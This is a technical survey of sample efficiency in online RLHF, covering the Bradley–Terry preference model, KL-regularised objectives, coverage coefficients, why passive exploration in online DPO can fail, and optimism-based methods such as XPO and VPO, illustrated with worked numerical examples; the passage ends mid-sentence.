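# Sample efficiency of online RLHF and the use of imperfect reward models to guide exploration

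## Learning from comparisons: the setting and its terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's preferences. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses of the chosen kind. RLHF normally follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. RLHF uses little data compared with pre-training. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives figures of tens of millions of tokens for RLHF and trillions for pre-training.

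Preference data is expensive because somebody has to read and judge every pair. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes collecting large, high-quality preference datasets as costly and slow, and Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that feedback often limits training more than computation does.

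Offline RLHF learns from a fixed set of comparisons gathered before training, while online RLHF collects labels during training on responses that the model produces as it changes. Each label gives information only about the two responses compared and similar ones, so the number of labels that online RLHF needs depends on how the model explores. Researchers have tried to lower that number by steering the model towards informative responses and, more recently, by using existing reward models, including flawed ones, for guidance.

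### One round of online RLHF

The theory treats a language model as a *policy*, a rule π that gives each possible response y a probability π(y), given the prompt. The model before RLHF is the *reference policy*, π_ref. In Xie and colleagues' protocol, each round starts with a prompt. The current policy produces two responses, and a labeller (a person, or in many experiments a stronger model) picks one of them. The pair and its label are added to the comparisons from earlier rounds, and an update on all of them produces the policy for the next round. In one variant, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, which makes the analysis easier.

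In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a loop of this kind at realistic size, training a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts in batches of 64. In their online algorithm, the model generated sixteen responses to each prompt, and the labeller chose between two of them picked at random. After each batch, the algorithm updated a *reward model*, a network that scores responses and learns from the labeller's choices, and then used its scores to train the policy. The labeller was simulated by another reward model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The team also ran an intermediate scheme that gathers 400 batches (25,600 comparisons) with one policy, retrains from the starting point on all the data so far, and repeats.

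Foster and colleagues count sampled responses and labels separately, since an algorithm can use few of one and many of the other, as when it samples sixteen responses for one label. Below, "sample complexity" refers to the number of labels needed.

### From choices to rewards

To learn from a choice, an algorithm needs some assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r(y), which nobody observes, and that response y beats response y′ with probability

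σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. A single label is therefore noisy evidence. The algorithm estimates rewards by maximum likelihood, finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Preference labels reveal only differences in reward between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the choice probabilities nor the best policy. The Bradley–Terry model also rules out circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wu and colleagues analyse a more general preference model that allows such cycles and has no rewards, but most work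 on sample efficiency uses Bradley–Terry.

A toy case with one prompt and three possible responses shows where the difficulty lies. The reference policy produces response A with probability 0.90, B with probability 0.09 and C with probability 0.01. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, respectively.

### The objective and its solution

If reward were all that counted, the best policy would always answer C. RLHF does not normally aim for that. It maximises the *KL-regularised objective*

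J(π) = (average of r(y) over responses y from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes the policy for departing from the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty. Several theoretical papers use η = 1/β instead, so a large η means a weak penalty.

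Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, give the usual reasons for the penalty. Human labels are noisy and biased, and a policy can overfit to them. Maximising reward alone also tends to collapse the policy onto a single answer, and it can erase general knowledge that the model acquired in pre-training. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention another failure, in which a policy scatters bold type and emoji through its answers because they raise the learned reward. Asghari and colleagues penalise distance from a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters instead of a fixed reference policy, so results proved for a fixed reference do not automatically carry over to their algorithm.

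The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Define a policy π⋆ by

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log(π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

Now put this expression for the reward into J(π). The terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is

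J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the only optimal policy, and its value is β · log Z. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) states the result in the same form.

For the three responses at β = 1, the products π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) are 0.900, 0.245 and 0.201, with sum Z = 1.346. At β = 0.5 they are 0.900, 0.665 and 4.034, with sum 5.599. Dividing each product by the sum for its β gives the optimal policies.

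| Response | True reward | Reference policy | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| C | 3 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

Even the optimal policy sometimes gives the poor answer. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which treats RLHF as a contextual bandit problem (one decision per prompt, with no later consequences), considers this randomness an advantage of the formulation because it matches how generative models behave and how developers align them in practice. The penalty also limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. The *reward range*, R, is the difference between the largest and smallest possible true reward. Huang and colleagues show that the optimal policy can raise or lower a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(R/β) relative to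 the reference policy. With R = 3, the limit is about 20 at β = 1 and about 403 at β = 0.5. The actual increases for C are 15-fold and 72-fold.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same solution. It writes each reward as β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) plus a constant and substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant cancels because the formula depends only on differences between rewards. The policy then serves as its own reward model, and training consists of raising the probability that it assigns to the recorded human choices.

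### Value gap, regret and sample complexity

The *value gap* of a policy is the distance between its objective, under the true reward, and the optimum. The derivation above has already delivered a formula for it:

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

Huang and colleagues prove this identity and build much of their analysis on it. It means that a policy scores well on the objective exactly to the extent that its probability distribution is close to the optimal policy's. This doesn't hold without the penalty, because two policies can then earn almost the same reward while giving entirely different answers.

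In the example, the reference policy earns an average reward of 0.12 and incurs no penalty, so its value is 0.12. The optimal value at β = 1 is log 1.346, or 0.297, which leaves a gap of 0.177. At β = 0.5 the optimal value is 0.861 and the gap is 0.741. Most of each gap comes from C. Even with full knowledge of A and B, the best policy that never produces C has a gap of 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.64 at β = 0.5.

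*Regret* is the sum of the value gaps of all the policies used during training. A learner that stayed with the reference policy for 1,000 rounds at β = 1 would have a regret of 177. *Sample complexity* is the number of labelled comparisons a method needs to produce a policy with a value gap of at most some target ε. Regret counts poor policies tried along the way, while sample complexity depends only on the policy at the end, but a bound on regret still gives a bound on sample complexity. If the regret after T rounds is at most c·√T, then a policy picked at random from those rounds has an expected gap of at most c/√T, and about c²/ε² labels bring that down to ε. If regret grows only with the logarithm of T, the required number of labels grows roughly like 1/ε, so halving the target gap about doubles the labels instead of quadrupling them.

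### Coverage, and why the best response is hard to learn about

The learner needs an accurate reward estimate on the responses that the optimal policy would give, but its labels are for responses from some other policy. The *coverage coefficient* measures this mismatch. Huang and colleagues define it as the average ratio of the target policy's probability to the sampling policy's probability, taken over responses drawn from the target. With π⋆ as the target and π as the sampler, this is the sum of π⋆(y)² / π(y) over all responses y. It equals 1 when the two policies are identical and is large when the sampler rarely produces responses that are likely under the target.

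For the reference policy at β = 1, responses A, B and C contribute 0.50, 0.37 and 2.23 to the coefficient, for a total of 3.1. At β = 0.5 they contribute 0.03, 0.16 and 51.9, for a total of about 52. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy's probability concentrates on C, and the coefficient approaches 100, the inverse of C's reference probability.

The coverage coefficient matters because it relates a reward estimate's error on the target's responses to its error on the sampler's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the target's responses is at most the square root of the coefficient times the root-mean-square error on the sampler's responses. Suppose the learner has the rewards of A and B exactly right but estimates C's reward as 2 when it is 3. On the reference policy's responses, the root-mean-square error is only 0.1, because C is rare there. On the optimal policy's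 responses, the average error is 0.15 at β = 1 and 0.72 at β = 0.5, just under the inequality's bounds of 0.18 and 0.72. If the learner then adopts the policy that is optimal for its mistaken estimate, its value gap is 0.04 at β = 1 and about six times as large, 0.23, under the weaker penalty of β = 0.5.

Papers on RLHF use the word coverage for more than one quantity, so their bounds are not interchangeable. Foster and colleagues use the largest ratio of optimal to reference probability, which is 15 and 72 at the example's two values of β, while Huang and colleagues use the average ratio. Foster and colleagues informally interpret their quantity as the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy before a high reward appears by chance. This interpretation is rough, since the expected wait for C is 100 draws. Zhao and colleagues define coverage in terms of rewards, as how much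 two candidate reward functions can disagree on a single response relative to their typical disagreement on responses from the reference policy. If the three responses' rewards can vary independently, the squared version of this coefficient is 100 at both values of β.

Correcting the mistake about C is slow when both responses come from the reference policy. In 1,000 such rounds, the two responses are identical about 818 times, and those labels provide no information. About 162 rounds compare A with B. Only about 20 compare C with another response, 18 of them with A. C should win about 17 of those 18 comparisons if its reward is 3, and about 16 if its reward is 2, so the labels barely distinguish the two cases. With only 100 rounds, there is a 13% chance that C never appears. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes the same dependence for Best-of-N sampling, where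 a model writes N responses and a scorer keeps the best. If the base model seldom writes good responses, a small batch of samples will probably not contain one for the scorer to keep.

The example overstates the difficulty in one way, because A and B reveal nothing about C, whereas real reward models generalise, so a label on one response also gives information about similar ones. It also understates the difficulty, because a language model chooses among an enormous number of possible responses, and an unusual but excellent answer can easily have a probability far below one in a hundred.

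Online learning should help because the policy that generates the responses changes during training. Once a few labels have raised the estimate for C, the policy produces C more often, and more of the later labels concern it. If both responses came from the optimal policy for β = 1, C would appear in 28% of pairs, compared with 2% under the reference policy. But the policy must first produce C often enough to collect those first few labels. Relying on the current policy's randomness for this is called *passive exploration*, and Xie and colleagues proved that it can fail when the reference policy gives the best response too little probability. The alternative, *deliberate exploration*, picks responses because their quality is uncertain or because a label on them would be informative.

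## 2021–2024: why exploration became the bottleneck

### Early guarantees that did without the reference policy

Theoretical work on learning from comparisons grew out of *dueling bandits*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed set and sees only which one wins. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) extended the problem to sequences of decisions. In each round, the learner runs two policies to produce two trajectories (for a language model, a trajectory is a prompt followed by the tokens of a response). A judge then picks a winner, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner has to work out the weights.

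To explore, their algorithm estimates the weights from the comparisons so far and drops every policy that another clearly beats under that estimate. From the rest, it picks the two policies whose comparison involves the most uncertainty about the weights. Pacchiano and colleagues proved that regret, which here counts lost reward without a KL penalty, grows like d·√T over T rounds, ignoring logarithms and constants. Known lower bounds for linear bandits grow at the same rate, so there is little room for improvement. By the conversion in the previous section, a regret of d·√T means roughly d²/ε² labels for a gap of ε.

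The reference policy does not appear in this bound. In the example with responses A, B and C, each response can have its own feature, so d = 3. The algorithm would compare C with another response in the first or second round, because it has no information about C yet. It would do so whether the reference policy gives C a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, found that learning from comparisons is mostly no harder than learning from numerical rewards. Their method places an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the human labeller. The interface keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions all give roughly the same difference in reward between that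 trajectory and a fixed one. If they do, the interface returns that difference without consulting the labeller. If they don't, the labeller compares the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the win rate into a reward difference and discards the functions that no longer fit.

With this interface, the learning algorithm needs exactly as many trajectories as it would with numerical rewards. The number of human labels depends on how hard the reward function is to learn and how precise the rewards must be, but not directly on how many trajectories the algorithm generates. Wang and colleagues measure the difficulty by the *eluder dimension*, roughly the number of mistakes a learner can be forced to make before it identifies an unknown function. For rewards that are linear in d features, this is about d. The number of labels their first method needs grows at least with the square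 of this dimension. They also adapted an existing algorithm that acts on the most favourable model still consistent with the data. Its label requirement grows only linearly with the dimension, but includes an additional factor for the size of the set of candidate reward functions.

These guarantees depend on noisy labels. Wang and colleagues show that if the labeller always picks the better trajectory, the best policy can be impossible to identify, because the noise carries information about the size of reward differences. Without it, the labels give only the order. The same is true under the KL-regularised objective. Such a labeller would make the same choices whether the rewards of A, B and C were 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 2, but the optimal policies would differ.

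Nobody could run these algorithms on a language model. Pacchiano and colleagues' method searches over every possible policy that takes the whole history into account, and the number of such policies grows faster than exponentially. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. The method also requires a fixed list of features in which the reward is linear, while a neural reward model learns its own features. Wang and colleagues allow much more general reward functions, but their interface has to check whether all the functions that fit the data agree on a new response, and no practical procedure can do this exactly for neural networks. Xie and colleagues reviewed this literature in 2024 and similarly divided earlier methods into those that relied on unrealistic assumptions about rewards and those that were computationally infeasible to implement faithfully.

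Developers were collecting comparisons first, then fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the policy. Wang and colleagues pointed out that, unless a good dataset already exists, collecting those comparisons means solving an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

### What a fixed dataset can teach

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) examines how good the dataset has to be. Its algorithm fits a reward function to a fixed set of N comparisons by maximum likelihood, then collects all other reward functions that explain the data almost as well. It scores each policy by the least favourable function in this collection and returns the policy with the highest score. Because rewards are only known up to a constant, the algorithm scores policies relative to a fixed distribution of trajectories.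 If the data came from that distribution, the returned policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the one that generated the data.

Simplified slightly, the theorem bounds the distance between the returned policy and any target policy by

constant · κ · √(C · L / N).

C is a coverage coefficient for the target policy, and L is the logarithm of the effective number of candidate reward functions, which is about d for linear rewards. κ is the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope over the reward range and reflects how little information a label carries when one response is far better than the other. For a reward range of 3, κ is about 22. Zhan and colleagues show that C can be the largest ratio of target to sampling probability. The Cauchy–Schwarz step from the previous section allows the average ratio instead. Their theorem concerns expected reward without a KL penalty, but computing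 the penalty requires no labels, so the same argument covers the KL-regularised objective.

The error is thus proportional to the square root of the coefficient, and the number of labels needed for a given error is proportional to the coefficient. In the example, the coefficient was 3.1 at β = 1 and 52 at β = 0.5, so the bound requires about 3 times and 52 times as many labels, respectively, as for data drawn from the optimal policy, which has a coefficient of 1. If 1,000 labels suffice for some value gap at β = 1, the bound requires about 17,000 for the same gap at β = 0.5. Closing nine tenths of the initial gap, however, takes about the same number of labels under either penalty, because the reference policy starts about four times as far from the optimum at β = 0.5 (0.741 against 0.177).

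Zhan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can remove this dependence in the worst case. For any coefficient C above 1 and any method, there is a problem on which the expected error is at least of order √((C − 1)/N) once N is large. The number of labels needed to reach a given error on such problems therefore grows in proportion to the coefficient.

More labels from the same distribution eventually work, but most of them are wasted. Suppose the learner already knows the rewards of A and B and wants to estimate C's reward with a standard error of 0.1. If both responses come from the reference policy, the learner needs about 100,000 labels by the usual formula for logistic models, because so few pairs include C. Drawing both responses from the optimal policy for β = 1 reduces the number to about 6,800, and comparing C with B every time reduces it to about 950. In this example, choosing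 which responses to compare reduces the number of labels by a factor of about a hundred, with the same reward model and learning method.

Long responses make coverage worse. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward at each step, data that cover each step well are often sufficient. Zhan and colleagues show that such data can be insufficient when people compare whole trajectories. In the problems they construct, the coverage coefficient is C for one step and C^H for a trajectory of H steps. If a target policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the sampling policy does, the complete response is almost 14,000 times as likely. Generalisation between responses reduces this problem, and Zhan and colleagues' coefficient can be far smaller than the probability ratio when the class of reward functions is restricted.

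The least-favourable-reward step in their algorithm is computationally hard in general. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a version that is simple to train. Their theoretical algorithm reduces to the DPO loss plus a term that makes the policy imitate well-covered responses, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. In exchange, their bound on the gap is C²·√(L/N), with their own definitions of coverage and complexity, so the number of labels needed to guarantee a given gap grows with the fourth power of the coverage coefficient.

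Liu and colleagues use an example to show why the second term helps. It has three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset consists of one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β), which is minimized at π(b) = 0 for any positive value of π(a). A policy that answers a half of the time and c the other half therefore fits the data perfectly, although c is the worst response and does not appear in the dataset. Adding the imitation term, which rewards a high probability for a, leads to a policy that always answers a. In experiments with two series of Zephyr chat models, they found that the combined loss aligned the models better than DPO alone and reduced DPO's tendency to lower the probability of the preferred responses.

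This kind of caution is sensible when no more labels are coming, but not in the example with A, B and C. Because C has few labels, some plausible reward function gives it a low score, so a cautious algorithm avoids it, even though most of the value gap comes from C. An online learner can instead produce C to find out how good it is.

### Why online training did better

In 2024, as offline methods such as DPO were gaining popularity, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether sampling new responses from the policy during training was worth the effort. Their paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, first compares online and offline training in the context of reward over-optimisation, where a policy's score on a learned objective can keep rising while its true quality declines. Online methods clearly performed better. The team then ran ablations,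 changing one ingredient at a time, to find out why.

Neither limited coverage nor low-quality responses in the offline data could convincingly explain the gap by itself. The study also found that offline training made policies better at telling which of two responses people prefer but worse at writing good responses, while online training had the reverse effect. These results hint that the sampling process plays a central part, though the study did not work out a mechanism.

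Liu and colleagues' example with three responses shows that a policy can classify well and still generate badly. A policy that answers a half the time and c the other half correctly ranks a above b, so it classifies its dataset perfectly, but half of its answers are c, the worst of the three. This can happen because the DPO loss only constrains the probabilities of responses in the data, while the quality of generation depends on every response the policy might produce.

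*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses preference training in terms of coverage. The same three responses show how coverage can favour online training. Suppose training has just reached the policy that splits its answers between a and c. An offline learner gets no new data and stays there. An online learner draws its pairs from this policy, and half of them compare a with c. Response a wins 73% of these comparisons, so the next updates make c less likely. Online data thus come to cover whatever the policy currently does, including its mistakes, whereas a fixed dataset would have to cover in advance every mistake that training might make.

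This partly reconciles the coverage argument with the DeepMind experiments. A dataset's variety matters less than whether it includes the responses the policy has begun to favour, which change during training. The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't establish how much of the measured gap comes from correcting such mistakes and how much from other differences between the methods.

Online sampling corrects overestimates but not underestimates. If the learner overrates a response, the policy produces it more often, and the resulting labels lower the estimate. If the learner underrates a response or has never seen it, the policy seldom produces it, so no labels arrive to raise the estimate. Xie and colleagues therefore separate two problems that discussions of offline training tend to merge. Offline DPO may do worse than online methods because it never samples from its own policy. The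 second problem is poor coverage by the reference policy, which can cause online methods to fail as well.

### How passive exploration can fail

Xie and colleagues proved this for *online DPO*, which draws both responses from the current policy and updates it by minimising the DPO loss on all labels so far. Their proposition assumes a single prompt with two possible responses and a β between zero and log(2)/8, which is about 0.087. For every such β there is a reference policy with the following property. For any number of rounds T up to

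½ · exp(1/(8β)),

there is a constant probability that every policy online DPO produces, from the first to the one after round T, has a value gap of at least 1/8.

The proof uses a good response with reward 1 and a mediocre one with reward ½. The reference policy gives the good response a probability of only exp(−1/(8β)). The algorithm has very little to learn, since it only chooses between the reference policy and the optimal one.

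Training starts from the reference policy. In the first round, both responses are mediocre with probability (1 − p)², which is at least 1 − 2p. The labeller then has to choose between two copies of the same answer. The winner and loser terms in the DPO loss cancel, so the loss is log 2 for every policy. Both candidate policies therefore fit the data equally well, and the algorithm may keep the reference policy. If it does, the second round starts exactly where the first one did. Until the good response appears, the labels carry no information and the policy doesn't change, so the good response remains just as rare. The chance that it hasn't appeared after 1/(2p) rounds is about 37%.

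The argument depends on the algorithm choosing the reference policy over the optimal policy when both fit an uninformative dataset equally well. This is the natural outcome in practice, because a pair of identical responses gives the DPO loss a gradient of zero, so gradient descent that starts from the reference policy stays there.

A policy that always gives the good response earns a reward of 1. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1/p), or 1/(8β), so the penalty after multiplying by β is 1/8 and the policy's value is 7/8. The reference policy earns slightly more than ½ and has no penalty. The gap between the two values is close to 3/8 when p is small and never falls below the 1/8 in the proposition.

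The bound becomes severe quickly as β falls:

| β | Reference probability of the good response | Rounds covered by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

A learner that deliberately compared the two responses would avoid all this. The good response wins 62% of these comparisons, so about 70 are enough to put its win rate two standard errors above one half, regardless of β.

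The bound depends exponentially on 1/β because Xie and colleagues choose a rarer good response for each smaller β. Lowering β does not by itself slow online DPO down. With a fixed reference policy, the good response takes about 1/(2p) rounds to appear on average for any β, as long as the policy hasn't moved. The bound describes the rarest response that would still be worth finding, which depends on the penalty. Under a strong penalty, very rare responses aren't worth producing often, so missing them does little harm, but under a weak one the optimal policy may rely almost entirely on a response that the reference policy practically never gives.

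The size of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments, which is slightly outside the proposition's range, but the proposition's rewards differ by only ½. If the same construction uses a reward difference of 3 and β = 0.1, the good response has a reference probability of about 1 in 1,800, and online DPO can remain stuck for about 900 rounds with a gap of at least 0.75.

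The result applies to offline DPO as well as to the algorithm in the proposition. The stuck policy is the reference policy throughout, so its data are the same as data collected in advance. Iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of labels between updates, has the same difficulty.

### What the worst case leaves open

The proposition establishes that a bad reference policy exists, but not how often pretrained language models resemble it. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning are supposed to make good answers likely, and for many prompts ordinary sampling can probably find the better answers easily. Experiments at the time also suggested this. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which iterative DPO with purely passive exploration already performed significantly better than offline DPO.

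The construction also rules out generalisation, so a learner can discover the good response only by sampling it. In a language model, training on a label that favours a clear explanation over a muddled one can make other clear explanations more likely, even ones the model has never produced. Depending on the model and the task, it may then reach an excellent response through a series of smaller improvements.

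The proposition also assumes that every pair of samples uses a label, even when the two responses are identical. A practical system can draw many responses, discard duplicates and send only distinct pairs to the labeller. For a response with a probability of 1 in 518, this replaces hundreds of wasted labels with computation, but it doesn't help with a response whose probability is 1 in 72 billion.

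The worry remains serious for the novel proofs and programs that interested Xie and colleagues, where people can often recognise a correct answer more easily than they can produce one. A correct new proof may consist of hundreds of tokens, many of which the reference policy assigns low probability. Because these probabilities multiply, passive sampling is unlikely to find the proof, however reliable the labeller is.

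Later papers proved positive results for greedy sampling under different assumptions, so the proposition does not rule out every method without an exploration bonus. In 2024, though, it meant that algorithm designers had to choose between methods that explored well in theory but could not be run and practical methods that could fail to explore. Xie and colleagues' own method, XPO, adds a single term to the DPO loss to make the policy explore.

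## 2024–2025: exploring through optimism, and the cost of lopsided comparisons

Xie and colleagues built XPO on *optimism*, a standard way of exploring in reinforcement learning. An optimistic learner considers all the reward functions that fit its labels and acts on one that predicts a high value. The policy earns a high reward if the prediction is right; otherwise, the learner gets labels that contradict that reward function and rules it out.

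In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the labels so far have established rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B but never involved C, so every value in C's possible range, from 0 to 3, fits them equally well. At β = 1, a reward of 0 for C leads to a policy that produces C 0.9% of the time, while a reward of 3 leads to one that produces it 15% of the time. An optimistic learner assumes 3, and a cautious offline learner assumes 0. If C's true reward were 0, the optimistic learner would soon discover the error. A reward of 3 implies that C beats A 95% of the time, but C would win only half of their comparisons. After five such comparisons, a reward of 0 would typically be about 70 times as likely as a reward of 3. Collecting them would take about 37 rounds if the second response in each pair came from the reference policy.

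Bandit algorithms usually apply this principle by computing a confidence interval for each reward and acting on its upper end, but such intervals are extremely difficult to compute for a neural network. In late May 2024, three groups independently published nearly the same workaround. Their methods were XPO, SELM (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Exploring Language Models*) and VPO (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*). All three add a single term to the DPO loss and never estimate uncertainty explicitly. Other methods do estimate it, using ensembles of reward models or, in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), counts.

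### From high value to one extra term

An optimistic learner searches for a reward function that fits the labels well and has a high optimal value. It can score each candidate by its fit plus α times that value, where α sets the degree of optimism. This score has no maximum, because adding 100 to every reward leaves the fit unchanged and raises the value by 100.

Cen and colleagues remove this freedom with a fixed *calibration policy*, π_cal. They consider only reward functions whose average over responses from π_cal is zero. The solution of the KL-regularised objective then gives the optimal value almost for free. For any reward function r with optimal policy π_r, the earlier formula rearranges to

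β · log Z = r(y) − β · log(π_r(y) / π_ref(y)).

The left side is the optimal value, and it is the same whichever response y appears on the right. Averaging the right side over responses from π_cal therefore changes nothing, except that the reward term becomes zero:

optimal value = −β · (average of log(π_r(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses y from π_cal).

A reward function has a high optimal value exactly when its optimal policy assigns low average log-probability to the calibration policy's responses. The learner no longer has to search over reward functions, because DPO already uses the policy as its own reward model. It only needs to add the average log-probability of those responses, times αβ, to the loss.

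If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the bonus on the right side becomes β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), which equals the improvement over the reference policy as measured by the reward function. In the example at β = 1, this improvement is 0.05 if C's reward is 0 and 0.18 if it is 3. The bonus grows when the policy becomes unlikely to give responses that the reference policy often gives. The KL penalty has the two policies in the opposite order, so it grows when the policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

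Cen and colleagues also use the term for offline learning, with its sign reversed. Minimising the loss then raises the probability of the calibration policy's responses, so the term acts like the imitation term that Liu and colleagues added to DPO.

### How XPO works

In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy. A labeller picks the winner, and the next policy is the one that minimises

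−Σ log σ(β · log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − β · log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))) + α · Σ log π(ỹ).

Both sums run over all rounds so far, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the winner and loser of each round. The sum with the sigmoid is the ordinary DPO loss, which makes the policy's implicit rewards agree with the labels. The other sum lowers the probability of the responses that came from the reference policy, whether they won or lost. The DPO loss keeps the probabilities close to what the labels support where there are many labels, so the extra term moves probability from the reference policy's usual answers to the alternatives mainly where labels are few.

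This solves the two-response problem on which online DPO gets stuck. After a round with two copies of the mediocre response, the DPO loss is the same for the reference policy and the optimal policy, but XPO's extra term is much lower for the optimal policy. XPO therefore switches to the optimal policy after a single round, even if the reference policy gives the good response a probability of one in 72 billion.

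The example makes the method look better than it would in practice, because it has only one alternative to the reference policy. In a real network, the extra term determines which responses become rarer, but where the freed probability goes depends on how the network generalises. It could go to nonsense as easily as to a new proof, and any shift towards nonsense would have to be corrected using the next labels.

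Zhang and colleagues argue that the term penalises responses with low implicit reward the most. Its gradient lowers the probability of each response the policy generates, with weight exp(−r̂(y)/β), where r̂ is the policy's implicit reward. For the optimal policy in the example at β = 1, the weight for A is about 20 times the weight for C. They conclude that SELM reduces DPO's tendency to favour unseen responses indiscriminately. The argument holds once the implicit rewards are roughly right, but it is weaker for unlabelled responses, because their implicit rewards are only extrapolated.

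The three algorithms differ mainly in where they get their responses.

| Algorithm | Responses that the labeller compares | Responses that the extra term makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | The reference policy's responses in those comparisons |
| VPO | Two from the current policy | Responses from a fixed calibration policy |
| SELM | One from the latest policy, ranked with two from an existing dataset | The latest policy's responses |

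Xie and colleagues consider their choice of sampler important. They note that when both responses come from the current policy and β is small, the algorithm can fail to explore adequately even if the reference policy has good coverage. Their theory also allows other choices for the second response, including a random draw from all earlier policies.

### Coverability and XPO's guarantee

The coverage coefficient depends on how often the reference policy produces good responses, and XPO is supposed to work even when it rarely does. Its guarantee therefore uses *coverability*, which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover every candidate policy at once:

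C_cov = the minimum, over sampling distributions μ, of the largest ratio π(y)/μ(y) for any candidate policy π and response y.

The algorithm never has to find this distribution, which appears only in the proof. With three possible responses, the coverability C_cov is at most 3 whatever the reference probabilities are, because giving each response a probability of one third keeps the ratio at or below 3. By contrast, the largest ratio of optimal to reference probability in the example is 72 at β = 0.5, and it can approach a billion if C's reference probability is one in a billion.

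With 10^500 possible responses, the same argument only limits coverability to at most 10^500. Coverability is much smaller when the candidate policies have a lot in common. It is also at most N for any set of N policies, since an equal mixture of them covers each one with a ratio of at most N. Xie and colleagues do not estimate coverability for a language model, so its size in practice is unclear.

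Their theorem assumes that the candidate policies include the optimal one and that β · |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| never exceeds some number V, which they expect to be about the size of the reward range R. With a suitable α, the best policy from T rounds has, with high probability, a value gap of at most

constant · (V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov · L / T),

where L contains logarithms of T and of the number of candidate policies. The proof bounds the average gap over the rounds, so regret is at most T times this expression and grows like √T. For a target gap ε, the number of labels grows like C_cov/ε², multiplied by (V + R)² · e^(4R).

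The proof explains why XPO compares the current policy with the reference policy. For any policy π, define its reward error on a response as

e(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y).

The value gap of π is then exactly

β · (average of log π(y) − log π⋆(y) over π_ref) + (average of e(y) over π) − (average of e(y) over π_ref).

XPO's extra term keeps the part with the logarithms small. The remaining difference is the error in predicting how much better the current policy's responses are than the reference policy's, and XPO's labels provide information about such pairs. But the past labels were collected with earlier policies, so the current policy might favour responses about which those labels provide little information. Coverability limits how often this can happen, because each time it does, XPO adds labels in a region that had few.

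Nothing in this bound grows like exp(1/β), so for small β it improves on what passive exploration can guarantee. VPO's bound does not. For rewards that are linear in d features, with parameters of size at most C, Cen and colleagues bound regret by

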